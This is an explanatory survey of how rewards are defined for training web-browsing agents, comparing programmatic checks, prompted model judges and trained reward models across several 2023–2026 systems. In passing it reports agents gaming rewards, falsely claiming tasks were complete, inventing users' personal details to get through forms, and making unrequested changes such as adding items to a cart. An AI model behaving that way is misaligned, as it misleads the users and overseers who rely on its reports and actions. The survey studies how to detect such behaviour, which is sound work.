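# Reward models for web agents, and who defines success on an open-ended web task

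## What a reward is, and why web tasks do not come with one

A web agent is a language model, often one that reads images as well as text, that carries out tasks by operating a browser. It receives a request and a view of a page, then clicks, types and scrolls until it reports that it has finished. Many developers train these agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent attempts a task, the attempt receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make high-reward attempts more likely. The procedure has no other information about what the user wanted, so the training is limited by how well the reward measures that.

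Many games have a built-in score that can serve as the reward. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), a platform on which agents used games and websites through screen, keyboard and mouse, included a sped-up version of Pong with scores from −21 to 21. An agent reached 17 after an hour of training, while people playing the same version scored no higher than −11. Because the score is the objective of the game, nobody had to judge separately how well the agent had played.

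*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the example request "book the cheapest available flight from Seattle to Boston on June 3rd". When the agent stops, the browser may show a confirmation page, an error message or a half-completed form, none of which is a number. Someone has to turn the outcome into a number, and must first decide what that number should depend on. For example, they have to decide whether a fare with two changes and a night in an airport counts, and how to score the agent if the cheapest seat sold out while it was typing the passenger's name.

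### The terms

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. Rosset and colleagues represent it as an alternating sequence of screenshots and actions, ranging from a handful of steps for a simple form to hundreds for a long task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that assess trajectories, also includes the agent's written reasoning in the record.

An agent usually receives its reward only once, at the end of a task. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, describes the typical reward as 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not, with nothing for the 50 to 200 steps on the way. One common way to train an agent with this single number is to compare several attempts at the same task. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small agent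 on live websites, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful attempt gets a value of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes every action in the successful attempt more likely and every action in the failures less likely, whether or not the action was sensible. If all four attempts earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare, and *OpenWebRL* discards the group. The calculation takes the rewards as given, so a 1 awarded by mistake affects training as much as a correct one.

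An outcome reward depends on whether the agent reached the goal, while a process reward depends on how well it carried out the steps, regardless of the result. Rosset and colleagues compute the process reward from a rubric, a list of separate criteria that are each worth points. They divide the points earned by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply. Their outcome reward is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. An agent that buys the product along with a warranty nobody asked for also fails on outcome, but loses only part of its process score.

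One way to produce these numbers is a programmatic check, which is code that inspects the agent's answer or the state of the site. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) gives an example. On a copy of an apartment-rental site, the agent must sort the listings for Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and minimum rent of the first. A few lines of code run the same query directly on the copied site and check that the agent's answer contains the name returned, Reed-Hill Apartments.

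The other way is to use a judge, a model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the task succeeded. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model working from instructions alone. A reward model, in the strict sense, is a judge trained to supply reward. Much of the literature uses the term more loosely. Sun and colleagues, for example, apply it both to trained judges and to general-purpose models used to supply reward. The strict sense is more useful because it distinguishes trained judges from prompted ones, which lets us ask whether training a judge is worth the trouble.

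People could in principle do the judging, but it would take a great deal of time. Sun and colleagues had three annotators read each trajectory and sent disagreements to senior reviewers, which took roughly 800 hours for 1,019 trajectories. A typical training run in *OpenWebRL* needs 43,200 verdicts, which would take about 34,000 hours at the same rate. Even with a single quick reader per attempt, it would take thousands of hours.

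A judge can err by accepting a failed attempt, which is a false positive, or by rejecting a successful one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted.

A judge's precision depends partly on the agent it evaluates. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 20 succeed. The judge accepts 16 of the 20 successes and 8 of the 80 failures. Its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%, but a third of the attempts it accepts are failures, so its precision is 67%. If the agent succeeded half the time, a judge with the same error rates would have a precision of 89%. Precision is therefore lowest for weak agents, which most need training. A false success is a failed attempt in which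 the agent reports the task as completed.

### What changes on a live website

Websites do offer some evidence of success. Hu and colleagues argue that graphical interfaces are better than plain text in this respect, since an action leaves traces such as a new address in the browser, a changed page or a confirmed database transaction. They also caution against assuming that these signals are complete or impossible to game. But on an airline's own website, the trainer sees only the browser's side, and the booking is stored in the airline's database. Chae and colleagues could write their check because they had built the copy of the site, including its database.

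A game can also be restarted at the press of a key. Trial and error depends on such restarts, and attempts can be compared only if they all faced the same task. On a live site, the first attempt may take the last cheap seat or leave an item in the basket, which changes the task for the next attempt. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) write in *WebAnything* that live execution complicates the starting state, reproducibility and safe isolation.

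A reward of 0 may also come from a problem with the website rather than a mistake by the agent. Yang and colleagues encountered pop-ups, redirects, bot detection, blocking and network failures, and Hu and colleagues add redesigns and tests in which a company shows different visitors different versions of a page. Rosset and colleagues' process score penalizes the agent for choosing the wrong product or giving up after one failed attempt, but not for a sold-out product or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out). Sun and colleagues discard badly blocked runs before anyone labels them, so that the failures in their data are the agent's. Both approaches seem reasonable, though each requires someone to decide which obstacles a competent agent should have got around.

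Users often leave requirements out of their requests. In a transcript from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents that serve customers through conversation and software tools, a user wants to fly from New York to Seattle on 20 May. The agent finds two direct flights, leaving at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. The user only then mentions not wanting to leave before 11 a.m. An agent that had already booked the cheaper flight would have met every condition stated up to that point and bought a ticket the user did not want. A reward based only on the original wording could not detect the mistake. Chae and colleagues see the same weakness in model-generated training tasks, which often have several valid answers.

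Finally, an agent's mistakes on the web can harm people, unlike its mistakes in a game such as Pong. An agent learning to book flights by trial and error on a live site will book wrong flights with somebody's money, and Chae and colleagues note that its actions may also interfere with other users or break a platform's rules. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes training environments for computer-use agents, uses the term "critical points" for steps at which the agent should pause and consult the user before acting. Its developers found that checks for correctness and efficiency both missed attempts in which the agent had made up personal information that it should have asked for. If the reward depends only on the final page, an agent that invents an email address to get through a sign-up form will be rewarded for reaching that page and encouraged to do the same again.

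### From Universe to language-model agents

Most of these difficulties were visible at the start. OpenAI released Universe in December 2016 with a thousand Flash games, only 100 of which had reward functions. The games stored their scores in too many different ways for a program to read them from memory, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the digits off the screen. When OpenAI asked for more software to include, it said good candidates would have an on-screen number or well-defined objectives.

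Universe also contained browser tasks. Eighty of them, called Mini World of Bits, used small artificial pages and ranged from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a mock email program. In a more realistic task, the agent received a flight's details and had to search for that flight on an airline-style interface. OpenAI ran this task on cached recordings of real sites, in part to avoid "booking lots of real flights".

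In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) named two main challenges: collecting a large and varied set of web tasks, and giving those tasks a well-defined reward and a reproducible form even though the web keeps changing. Crowdworkers wrote the tasks as questions and demonstrated the answers on real websites, while the platform stored the web traffic to build an offline approximation of each site. This gave the tasks a fixed starting point and a known answer, but it also confined agents to what the recording had captured. Xie and colleagues still raise this objection to replay. They instead rebuild websites automatically as working copies that a trainer can reset, and have made 244 so far.

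Early agents also struggled to reach rewards in the first place. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) observed in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* that a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence in tasks such as booking flights. An agent that starts by acting almost at random may never reach a reward, and then it has nothing to learn from. OpenAI had run into the same problem in Universe and found that imitating human demonstrations solved some of the tasks on which reinforcement learning had stalled.

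Language models changed the starting point for web agents because they can already read a page and follow an instruction. *Synapse* (2023), a method that prompts a language model with whole past trajectories, includes one for booking the cheapest one-way flight from Hartford. The model fills in the form, the toy website displays a single cheapest price of $92, and the model clicks the button to book it. The website's designer has already settled what "cheapest" means, so the model doesn't have to interpret it. Work on these toy pages led fairly directly to commercial products. A member of the team behind OpenAI's ChatGPT agent told an interviewer that the codename for its computer-use part was "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

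### Where the reward comes from, and whose standard it expresses

Designers of a reward must decide what produces the number (a program, a general-purpose model, a trained model or a person) and whose idea of success it should reflect. These decisions are easy to confuse but separate, and people disagree about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues mention a user who asks for a restaurant table through the booking service Resy and gets one through its competitor OpenTable. A programmer can write a check that accepts or rejects this result, and a judge can be instructed to do either. Whatever the designers choose, the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the result the user wanted. An agent may learn to raise the proxy without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking.

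Whether a web agent needs a reward model of its own is ambiguous in a similar way. "Of its own" can mean separate from the agent, or it can mean trained for web tasks. The default judge in *OpenWebRL* is GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model that is separate from the agent but that nobody on the project trained for the job. Yang and colleagues also trained a much smaller judge on 12,500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had labelled, and this judge is a reward model in both senses. Switching to it changed the source of the reward but largely kept the same standard, because the small judge had learned from GPT-4.1's verdicts.

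Researchers hold four competing views on where the reward should come from. The first is that programs should check success, on websites built or copied for that purpose. The second is that a capable general-purpose model can judge success from the trajectory, given suitable instructions. The third is that the agent needs a reward model trained for web tasks, because general models are too unreliable or too expensive as judges. The fourth is that no separate source of reward is needed, because an agent can learn from recorded demonstrations or from signals it produces itself.

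Existing systems roughly follow this division. Of the twelve earlier systems for training web agents that Yang and colleagues list, four used rule-based rewards, three a prompted judge, one a trained judge and one a mixture. The other three imitated recorded trajectories and have no reward listed. Only two of the twelve, PAE and WebGym, trained on the open web, and both used prompted judges.

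## The view that programs should check success

One argument for programs is that they can supply the many verdicts training needs. A run like *OpenWebRL*'s needs tens of thousands, and a few lines of code can produce them at almost no cost. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, adds that these checks are exactly reproducible, without the random variation in a language model's answers. This matters because training compares attempts at the same task. If a language-model judge accepts one attempt and rejects another that did the same thing, the agent learns from a difference that doesn't exist, whereas a program would give both attempts the same score.

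A program can also check success without relying on what the agent writes about itself. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed failed attempts and found some in which the agent wrote in its running notes that the task was nearly complete, although it had missed a click, left a form unsaved or never given an answer. Such notes may mislead a judge that reads them, but code that looks in the database for the saved form won't find it. An agent in training can't earn a reward from such code by writing a convincing claim of success, though it may still learn to exploit a gap in the code.

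### How WebArena checks a task

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an environment that many later systems use for training and testing. It contains working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and a shop's management system, along with a map and other reference tools. Researchers run the sites on their own machines, and scripts reset each site to the same starting state. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates.

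When the task is to find information, the program compares the agent's answer with a stored one. If the agent has to name the customer with the most cancellations, the answer must be exactly "Samantha Jones". If it has to give a customer's name and email address, any answer that contains both is accepted. When the task is to find a page, such as the list of code changes waiting for the user's review, the program compares the address in the browser with the expected one.

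When a task changes something on a site, the program has to check the site itself. One task asks the agent to post a question asking whether the user needs a car in NYC. The program finds the address of the newest post, opens the page and reads the text. The agent passes if the address contains "/f/nyc", which marks the New York forum, and the text contains "a car in NYC". The agent's route to the forum, including any wrong turns, doesn't affect the result.

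This check would misjudge some posts. It would wrongly reject "Do I need a car in New York City?" because the required words are missing, and wrongly accept a question about where to park a car in NYC. The program looks for features that its author expected a correct post to have, so its accuracy depends on how well the author predicted them.

Writing such checks takes skilled labour. Three of WebArena's developers programmed the checks on site state, and had to carry out each task in full and inspect the states along the way. Two annotators worked on every reference answer, and a third settled disagreements. Simple matching still failed for some answers. A walking time of "2h58min" can also appear as "2:58" or "2 hour 58 minutes", so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether such answers meant the same as the reference. WebArena's rules therefore include a prompted judge that only compares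 two short texts.

### Training on the rules

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WEBAGENT-R1*, used WebArena's default rules as the only reward in reinforcement learning. They first trained two small language models to imitate 9,460 recorded trajectories so that the agents could operate a browser. Each agent then attempted 647 training tasks several times each, in separate browser sessions that started from the same page. The rules scored each attempt 1 or 0, without a reward model.

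The larger agent, built on Llama-3.1-8B, completed 8.5% of 165 test tasks before any training, 20.6% after imitation and 44.8% after reinforcement learning. The smaller agent, built on Qwen-2.5-3B, completed 6.1%, 20.0% and 33.9% at the same stages. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger general model at the time, completed 39.4% without special training.

The same Llama model reached 42.4% with WebRL, an earlier method that trains a reward model to label new tasks. The 2.4-point gap is four tasks, and the two methods differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison can't establish that rules are better. But it suggests that a developer who already has rules can do without a reward model. The gains from reinforcement learning also varied by site. The smaller agent's success rose from 16.7% to 53.3% on GitLab but fell from 42.1% to 26.3% on the forum.

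The same kind of rule scored both the training and the test, on the same five sites. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the answer format that the rules accept.

### Copying websites to make them checkable

WebArena covers a handful of sites, and people wrote its checks by hand. In VeriEnv, a method published in March 2026, Chae and colleagues gave both jobs to language models. The method has four steps:

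1. A coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a real website and writes a working copy, including the database behind it. It then operates the copy in a browser and repairs what doesn't work.
2. The coding agent also writes a software interface through which a program can query the copy's data directly. The web agent never gets this access and sees only the pages.
3. A language model writes tasks, each with a short program that carries out the request through the interface. If the program runs, the task is possible, and its output supplies the answer for the check. The name of the Columbus apartment building came from a program of this kind.
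4. The web agent attempts the tasks in a browser, and the checks return 1 or 0.

Chae and colleagues created 149 sites and 7,400 tasks, at an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60 per site, including debugging and writing the tasks. They trained agents on 97 sites, leaving out any that appeared in the tests. They used the rewards to discard failed attempts and trained the agents to imitate the successful ones, a method known as rejection fine-tuning. They leave full reinforcement learning to future work, so it remains unknown how reliable the generated checks would be when an agent has thousands of chances to find their gaps.

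Both trained agents improved on sites they had never seen. Of the 165 WebArena tasks, an agent built on Qwen3-4B went from completing 13 (7.9%) to 23 (13.9%), and one built on Llama-3.2-3B went from 5 (3.0%) to 21 (12.7%). Performance generally rose with the number of copied sites used for training, which is encouraging because the method can produce more sites for a few dollars each.

Chae and colleagues also tested the agents on 220 tasks on live websites, where success rose from 13.2% to 20.5% for the Qwen agent and from 11.4% to 24.6% for the Llama agent. No program could check these tasks, so a model judge called WebJudge-7B scored them. The same Llama model reached 24.1%, one task fewer, after training on ADP, a large collection of demonstrations without checks. Chae and colleagues attribute that result to overlap between the collection and the test. Training on ADP slightly lowered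 the Qwen model's score.

In another experiment, which comes closer to comparing rewards, agents trained repeatedly on a copy of a single site improved more with VeriEnv than with PAE, which uses model-generated tasks and a model judge. Chae and colleagues describe a PAE attempt in which the agent never reached the recipe page it was meant to find, but the judge passed it because the page it did reach contained information that looked relevant. However, PAE also differs from VeriEnv in its tasks and in where the agent practises, so the reward may explain only part of the gap.

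Four graduate students examined a sample of 30 sites and tasks and found that 90% of the tasks were possible, but only 76% of the generated checks judged completion correctly. The most common cause of error was a database reset that filled the site with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. Rerunning the validation program fixes this particular fault, but until someone does, the check will reproducibly give the wrong result.

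### What the rules miss

AgentRewardBench, a test set from 2025, provides a broader measurement by comparing experts' verdicts on 1,302 web-agent trajectories with those of 12 model judges and of the rules. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9% for the rules. In the experts' view, about one in six of the attempts that the rules accepted had failed. Wrong rejections were the larger error, as the rules rejected 44% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. Precision and recall together imply that the success rate according to the rules was about two-thirds of the rate according to the experts.

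The problem persists with newer agents. In October 2026, Gan and colleagues published an audit of agents running on GPT-5.5, using the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, which people had already vetted. Across four settings, they re-examined every attempt that the rules had failed and overturned 47 verdicts. This raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the setting, and meant that the rules had missed between 15% and 25% of the successes in each setting. Some correct answers had failed because of their formatting. In other cases, the rule missed a change that the agent had made to the site, or the agent did the task but then stopped in a way the evaluator did not accept. Gan and colleagues did not re-examine the attempts that passed, so the audit doesn't show how many of those were failures.

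Errors like these can also distort comparisons between agents. By the rules' count, one agent succeeded 49 times with a limit of 15 steps but only 43 times with a limit of 25. After human review, the counts were 58 and 57, so evaluator errors explained almost all of the apparent decline.

Another objection is that on many live tasks, an outsider's program has nothing it can read to check success. Wan and colleagues point out that a rule usually needs its own code for each application and may stop working when the application changes. Stored answers also go out of date, for example when a question asks who runs a company and the company appoints a new chief executive. In tests of *Web$hell* (2026), an interface between agents and the web, the developers had to drop questions from one benchmark because the reference pages had disappeared or changed. Even on WebArena, which uses self-hosted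 sites, 23 of the 812 tasks could not run because a copy of Wikipedia they require was no longer available to download.

High coverage figures can make checking seem easier than it is. *TimeWarp* has programmatic checks for 229 of its 231 goals, but its designers chose the goals. VeriEnv likewise generates tasks with a single definite answer. Users don't choose requests for how easy they are to check. "Find me a good hotel near the conference" is an ordinary request, and no database query can determine whether an agent has found one.

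### An agent trained without the rules

Until recently, defenders of rules could reply that, despite their faults, rules still trained better agents than model judges did. Wan and colleagues tested this by training agents on a model-based reward instead of an environment's own rules. They believe it was the first such comparison.

Their judge, SeekJudge, is a reward model in the strict sense. It runs on a model with 9 billion parameters, which they trained on the outputs of larger models. SeekJudge first turns the screenshots and actions into a written timeline. It then looks for the evidence it needs by putting questions to one screenshot at a time, for up to eight rounds. Finally it rates the whole attempt on several scales, including how much of the goal the agent completed, and classifies every step. A small statistical model combines the ratings into a score for the attempt, and the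 reward is

reward = attempt score + 2 × average step score.

For example, a step that completes part of the goal scores +0.15, and a false claim of completion scores −0.15. The reward is therefore graded, whereas the rules give only 1 or 0.

The experiment used desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark in three areas: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. Wan and colleagues trained two agents separately in each area with each of four rewards. Two of the four rewards were existing model judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. The researchers scored every final test with OSWorld's own rules.

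| Reward used in training | Test success, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Test success, Qwen3-VL-8B | Training success, Qwen3-VL-8B | Rise in reward not confirmed by rules, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 22.9% | 30.2% | 56.2% | 0 by definition |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% | 48.9% | 4.2 points |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 45.5% | 25.0 points |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 42.8% | 2.9 points |

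Training on SeekJudge gave test success 3.3 points higher than training on the rules, averaged over both agents and all three areas. Training on the rules gave the highest success on the training tasks, as expected, because the same rules supplied both the reward and the score. The agents trained this way had learned to satisfy the rules on those tasks, and less of what they learned carried over to new ones.

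The experiment was small, with 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 test tasks in each area. The 3.3-point gap had a standard error of 1.15 points, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. But Wan and colleagues calculated the standard error from repeated runs on the same tasks, so it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from using so few tasks.

The last column of the table measures reward hacking. It is based on two pass rates recorded during training for the same attempts, one according to the judge and one according to the rules. If the judge's pass rate rises faster, the agent may be learning to satisfy the judge without doing the task. Under CUAJudge, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points and the rules' by only 5.1. Under SeekJudge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5. The measure treats the rules as correct, so it can't detect an agent that exploits them, and it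 counts a success that the rules missed as a sign of hacking.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of programmatic checks can answer that the SeekJudge result still depends on rules. Wan and colleagues used rules to score the test and to label the roughly 1,000 attempts used to fit the statistical model that combines ratings. When they replaced that model with one fitted on three existing benchmarks, SeekJudge still beat the rules by 6.1 points. However, they tried this with only one agent in one area, and one of the three benchmarks also takes its labels from rules. But scoring the test with rules should, if anything, have favoured the agents trained on rules, which makes SeekJudge's lead harder to dismiss.

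The reply is stronger on how far the result extends. Only one of the three areas, Chrome, concerns the web, although SeekJudge did well there, leading by 3.5 points with one agent and 6.1 with the other. The overall gain was 5.1 points for UI-TARS but only 1.5 for Qwen. On average, the other two judges both produced worse agents than the rules did. A developer who replaced the rules with an arbitrary model judge would probably have lost performance, and might not have noticed without the rules, because the pass rate as scored by CUAJudge itself rose by 30 points.

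Some of the rules' errors can also be fixed. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified, a revised release with audited tasks and reference answers, deterministic evaluators and version-controlled data. Gan and colleagues ran the original evaluator, so their error rates don't apply to the revised one. However, according to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), the new release checks many tasks by inspecting the traffic between the browser and the site. Some of these checks don't work for an agent that reaches a site through its programming interface, so the developers of one such agent had to build a separate evaluation that kept WebArena's older checks on answers and site state.

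Defenders can also argue that when the rules are wrong, they tend to reject a success rather than accept a failure, which is the less harmful error. On AgentRewardBench, the rules had higher precision than any model judge in Wan and colleagues' comparison, including SeekJudge, which had 74.2% precision and 79.2% recall. If a rule rejects a correct answer because of its format, the agent may learn to use another format, which does little damage. If it rejects every correct attempt at a task, the agent learns nothing from that task. Accepting a failed attempt is worse, because training then makes the failure more likely. This argument seems right for formatting errors, but less so where a rule accepts one valid way of doing a task and rejects another, since the agent will then learn to avoid a method that works.

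For live sites, defenders of this view propose training on copies and using the live web only afterwards. It is uncertain how much of the web this can cover. Chae and colleagues report that 39 of 136 sites failed to build, many for mundane reasons such as a missing script to start the server, and that sites built around video or documents are difficult to reproduce. They also deliberately kept payments and login mechanisms out of the interface that the checks use, so a check on a copied airline site could confirm that the agent had found the cheapest flight but not that it had paid for it.

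## The view that a general-purpose model can judge success

A person who looked through an agent's screenshots could usually tell whether it had found a good hotel near a conference. Supporters of the prompted judge expect a capable general-purpose model to do the same. Because the judge needs only a description of the task and a record of the attempt, a developer can use it on any live website that an agent can open, without a stored answer, task-specific code or access to the site's database.

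Some developers prefer to use a model as a judge even on sites they control. In *WEBLICA*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) train agents on recordings of real websites and on sites invented by a coding agent, all running on their own machines. They could have written programmatic checks for many of these sites, as Chae and colleagues did for their copies, but they use OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge because they consider many web tasks too open-ended for code or text matching.

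A judge can also catch mistakes that nobody anticipated. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the agent had to find the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. It searched for dentists, applied the five-star filter and named one 0.2 miles away. But the search location had stayed at Quincy, Washington, and the judge rejected the answer because the screenshots showed this. To write a check for this task, a programmer would have needed to know the right dentist in advance and update the answer whenever the ratings changed.

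### From the last screenshots to a list of criteria

Early judges worked from little evidence. The one that Pan and colleagues described in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024) looked only at the last screenshots, according to Rosset and colleagues. PAE (Proposer-Agent-Evaluator) then put a prompted judge into a training loop on the open web. In PAE, a model also proposes the tasks, so nobody has to write them by hand. But some of these tasks are ill-defined or impossible, as Bai, Taymanov and colleagues point out in *WebGym* (2026), and even a perfect judge would find no success to reward on the impossible ones.

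Bai and colleagues gave their judge a rubric for each of nearly 300,000 tasks. GPT-4o writes each rubric by breaking the request into separate facts. One task is to find an upcoming piano concert in the US or Canada by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition, and to give details of the pianist and the concert. Its rubric has nine facts: two on whether the concert qualifies, three on the pianist and four on the concert. GPT-4o then picks out the relevant screenshots and judges each fact. The agent earns a reward only if it satisfies all nine. For the few tasks that come with a known answer, that answer overrides the judge's verdict.

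Bai and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 80 trajectories. Using rubrics raised the judge's accuracy and precision but lowered its recall, because some rubrics were too strict. They consider this a good tradeoff for training, since missing a success does less harm than rewarding a failure.

An agent with 8 billion parameters was trained only on the attempts that earned a reward. Its success rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, all from websites it had not seen in training. Part of the rise could come from the agent learning what the evaluation accepts, as with the agents trained and tested on WebArena's rules.

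The judge in Kar and colleagues' system reads every screenshot and action, together with criteria written for the task. It labels each attempt "correct", "incorrect" or "website failure", and training excludes the website failures. The judge is instructed to use that label only if the agent was on a reasonable path when the site failed, and to mark the attempt incorrect if the agent had already made a fundamental mistake. After imitation and reinforcement learning with this judge, the largest of their agents completed 35.6% of tasks, up from 24.8%, averaged over three live benchmarks.

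Kar and colleagues report that their judge agreed with people 88% of the time. They don't say how many trajectories they compared, or how many of the disagreements were false positives. Both matter, because overall agreement can make a poor judge look good. If an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts, a judge that rejected every attempt would agree with people 80% of the time.

### Training on live websites

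The main evidence that an agent can learn from a prompted judge on the open web comes from OpenWebRL, which Yang and colleagues published in June 2026. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 412 attempts that GPT-4.1 had judged successful, all made by a much larger model of the same family. The small model then practised on about 2,200 live-website tasks selected from WebGym's collection, excluding any that overlapped with their tests.

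The reward comes partly from code. An attempt that ends because the agent kept producing malformed commands gets −1. One that runs out of steps, crashes or ends without a final answer gets 0 and is not sent to the judge. This saves money and prevents the judge from rewarding an attempt that did not finish.

For the remaining attempts, GPT-4.1 reads four things:

- the original request;
- the agent's final answer;
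- three recent screenshots;
- a written history of the agent's actions and their effects.

Software in the browser records the effects of the agent's actions in the history, such as a click opening a new page or a form field containing "New York, NY" although the agent typed something else. Under its instructions, GPT-4.1 must trust the screenshots if they conflict with the history, and must fail an attempt that completes only part of the request. It explains its reasoning, then gives a verdict. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure or an unreadable verdict. If GPT-4.1 doesn't respond in time, the training procedure can leave the attempt out.

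Yang and colleagues tested the agent on three sets of live tasks. WebVoyager has 595 tasks on popular websites, Online-Mind2Web has 300 longer tasks on 136 sites, and DeepShop has 150 shopping tasks with several requirements each.

| Stage of training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
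| After reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average by 16.4 points, more than imitation had, and took it past the 62.3% average of the model it had imitated. The judge's verdicts helped the agent find behaviour that worked better than what it had copied.

The agent seems to have learned from the judge's rejections as well as its acceptances. In a comparison run, Yang and colleagues trained the agent only on the attempts that the judge accepted, much as in WebGym. Its success rate in evaluation fell steadily and ended below 30%. The full method, which also makes the actions in rejected attempts less likely, raised the rate above 50%. The two runs also selected groups of attempts differently, so the rejections may not explain the whole gap. WebGym's agent improved without training on rejected attempts, but it used a much larger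 set of tasks.

The 43,200 verdicts in a typical run cost about $545, or 1.3 cents each. Yang and colleagues consider this an obstacle for researchers with small budgets, which is one reason they trained their smaller judge. Saving money with a cheap general-purpose model can make results worse. When they used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the reward went up but test success went down.

These results are weakened by the fact that models also scored the tests. GPT-4o judged WebVoyager and DeepShop, and OpenAI's o4-mini judged Online-Mind2Web. Neither was the judge used in training, which gives some protection because the agent could not practise against them. But all three judges are OpenAI models and may make the same errors. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 failed attempts by hand and traced 9 to unclear tasks or wrong verdicts. They report no similar inspection of the attempts that passed,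 where any false positives would be.

### Choosing what the judge sees

Three recent screenshots may be enough when the final page shows the result. On a longer task, the decisive evidence may appear much earlier, for example when the agent sets a filter or reads the price of a rival product. WebVoyager's own judge instead reads up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but no record of most of the agent's actions. Rosset and colleagues criticize this design because the final answer may contain claims the agent invented, and because the relevant screenshot can get lost among many irrelevant ones.

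Xue, Qi and colleagues designed WebJudge in 2025 to deal with both problems. It works in three steps:

1. A model extracts the key requirements from the request.
2. It rates each screenshot for relevance and keeps only the most relevant ones.
3. It decides whether the task succeeded from those screenshots and the full list of actions, without relying on the agent's final answer.

With o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge in the same test. But a judge that leaves out the final answer can miss failures when the task was a question, because the agent may have opened the right page and still given the user the wrong number.

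### The Universal Verifier

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues released a more elaborate prompted judge, the Universal Verifier. It divides the judgment among many calls to a general-purpose model, usually GPT-5.2. One of their examples is a request to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The verifier would handle an attempt at this task as follows:

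1. A model writes a rubric from the request alone, before it sees the attempt. Here the criteria are to identify the face wash, find it on Amazon and take the purchase as far as the agent may go without the user's permission.
2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. The verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each one, so a magazine page from early in the attempt can still serve as evidence for the first criterion.
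3. A model examines the selected screenshots and writes down what they show.
4. The verifier removes criteria that turned out not to apply. If a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are none, only one of the two purchases should count.
5. A model scores the rubric using the screenshots. The verifier compares the result with an earlier scoring based only on the agent's actions and text, since a discrepancy may reveal an invented claim.
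6. A separate call looks for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate, and the verifier produces the process score.
7. Another call gives the yes-or-no outcome verdict, and a final one classifies the agent's errors.

Several of these steps correct mistakes in earlier versions. When a single call wrote and scored the rubric, the model tended to choose criteria that matched what the agent had done. Models also added requirements that nobody had asked for. For example, one user wanted a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, but an early rubric also required ticket information and web links. The attempt scored 5 out of 9 and failed under that rubric, but it scored 5 out of 6 and passed under one limited to the request. Rosset and colleagues estimate that about half of the total improvement in agreement with people came from better rubrics.

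The rubric also has to avoid punishing one mistake several times. In another task, the agent had to list the members of two boy bands and report the net worth of the member with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier deducted points for the wrong choice but not for the search that followed. The outcome was still a failure, because the user received the wrong person's net worth.

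The agent also doesn't lose process points for obstacles outside its control, but it gets full credit for a blocked task only if it clearly reports the obstacle. If it gets around the obstacle and delivers the right result, it succeeds on both scores. A developer can therefore distinguish an agent that worked badly from one that met a broken website, which isn't possible with an outcome reward alone.

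The verifier looks for side effects, including actions that no rubric would list in advance. When a user asked an agent to compare two shops' shipping options for a coolant sensor, the agent put the sensor in the shopping cart, and the verifier reported this as an unrequested change. The verifier also checks the agent's claims against the pages the agent saw. One agent summarising a research paper reported an improvement of 6.2%, although the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. Even a careful person could have missed this error, because the sentence was plausible and the source was correct.

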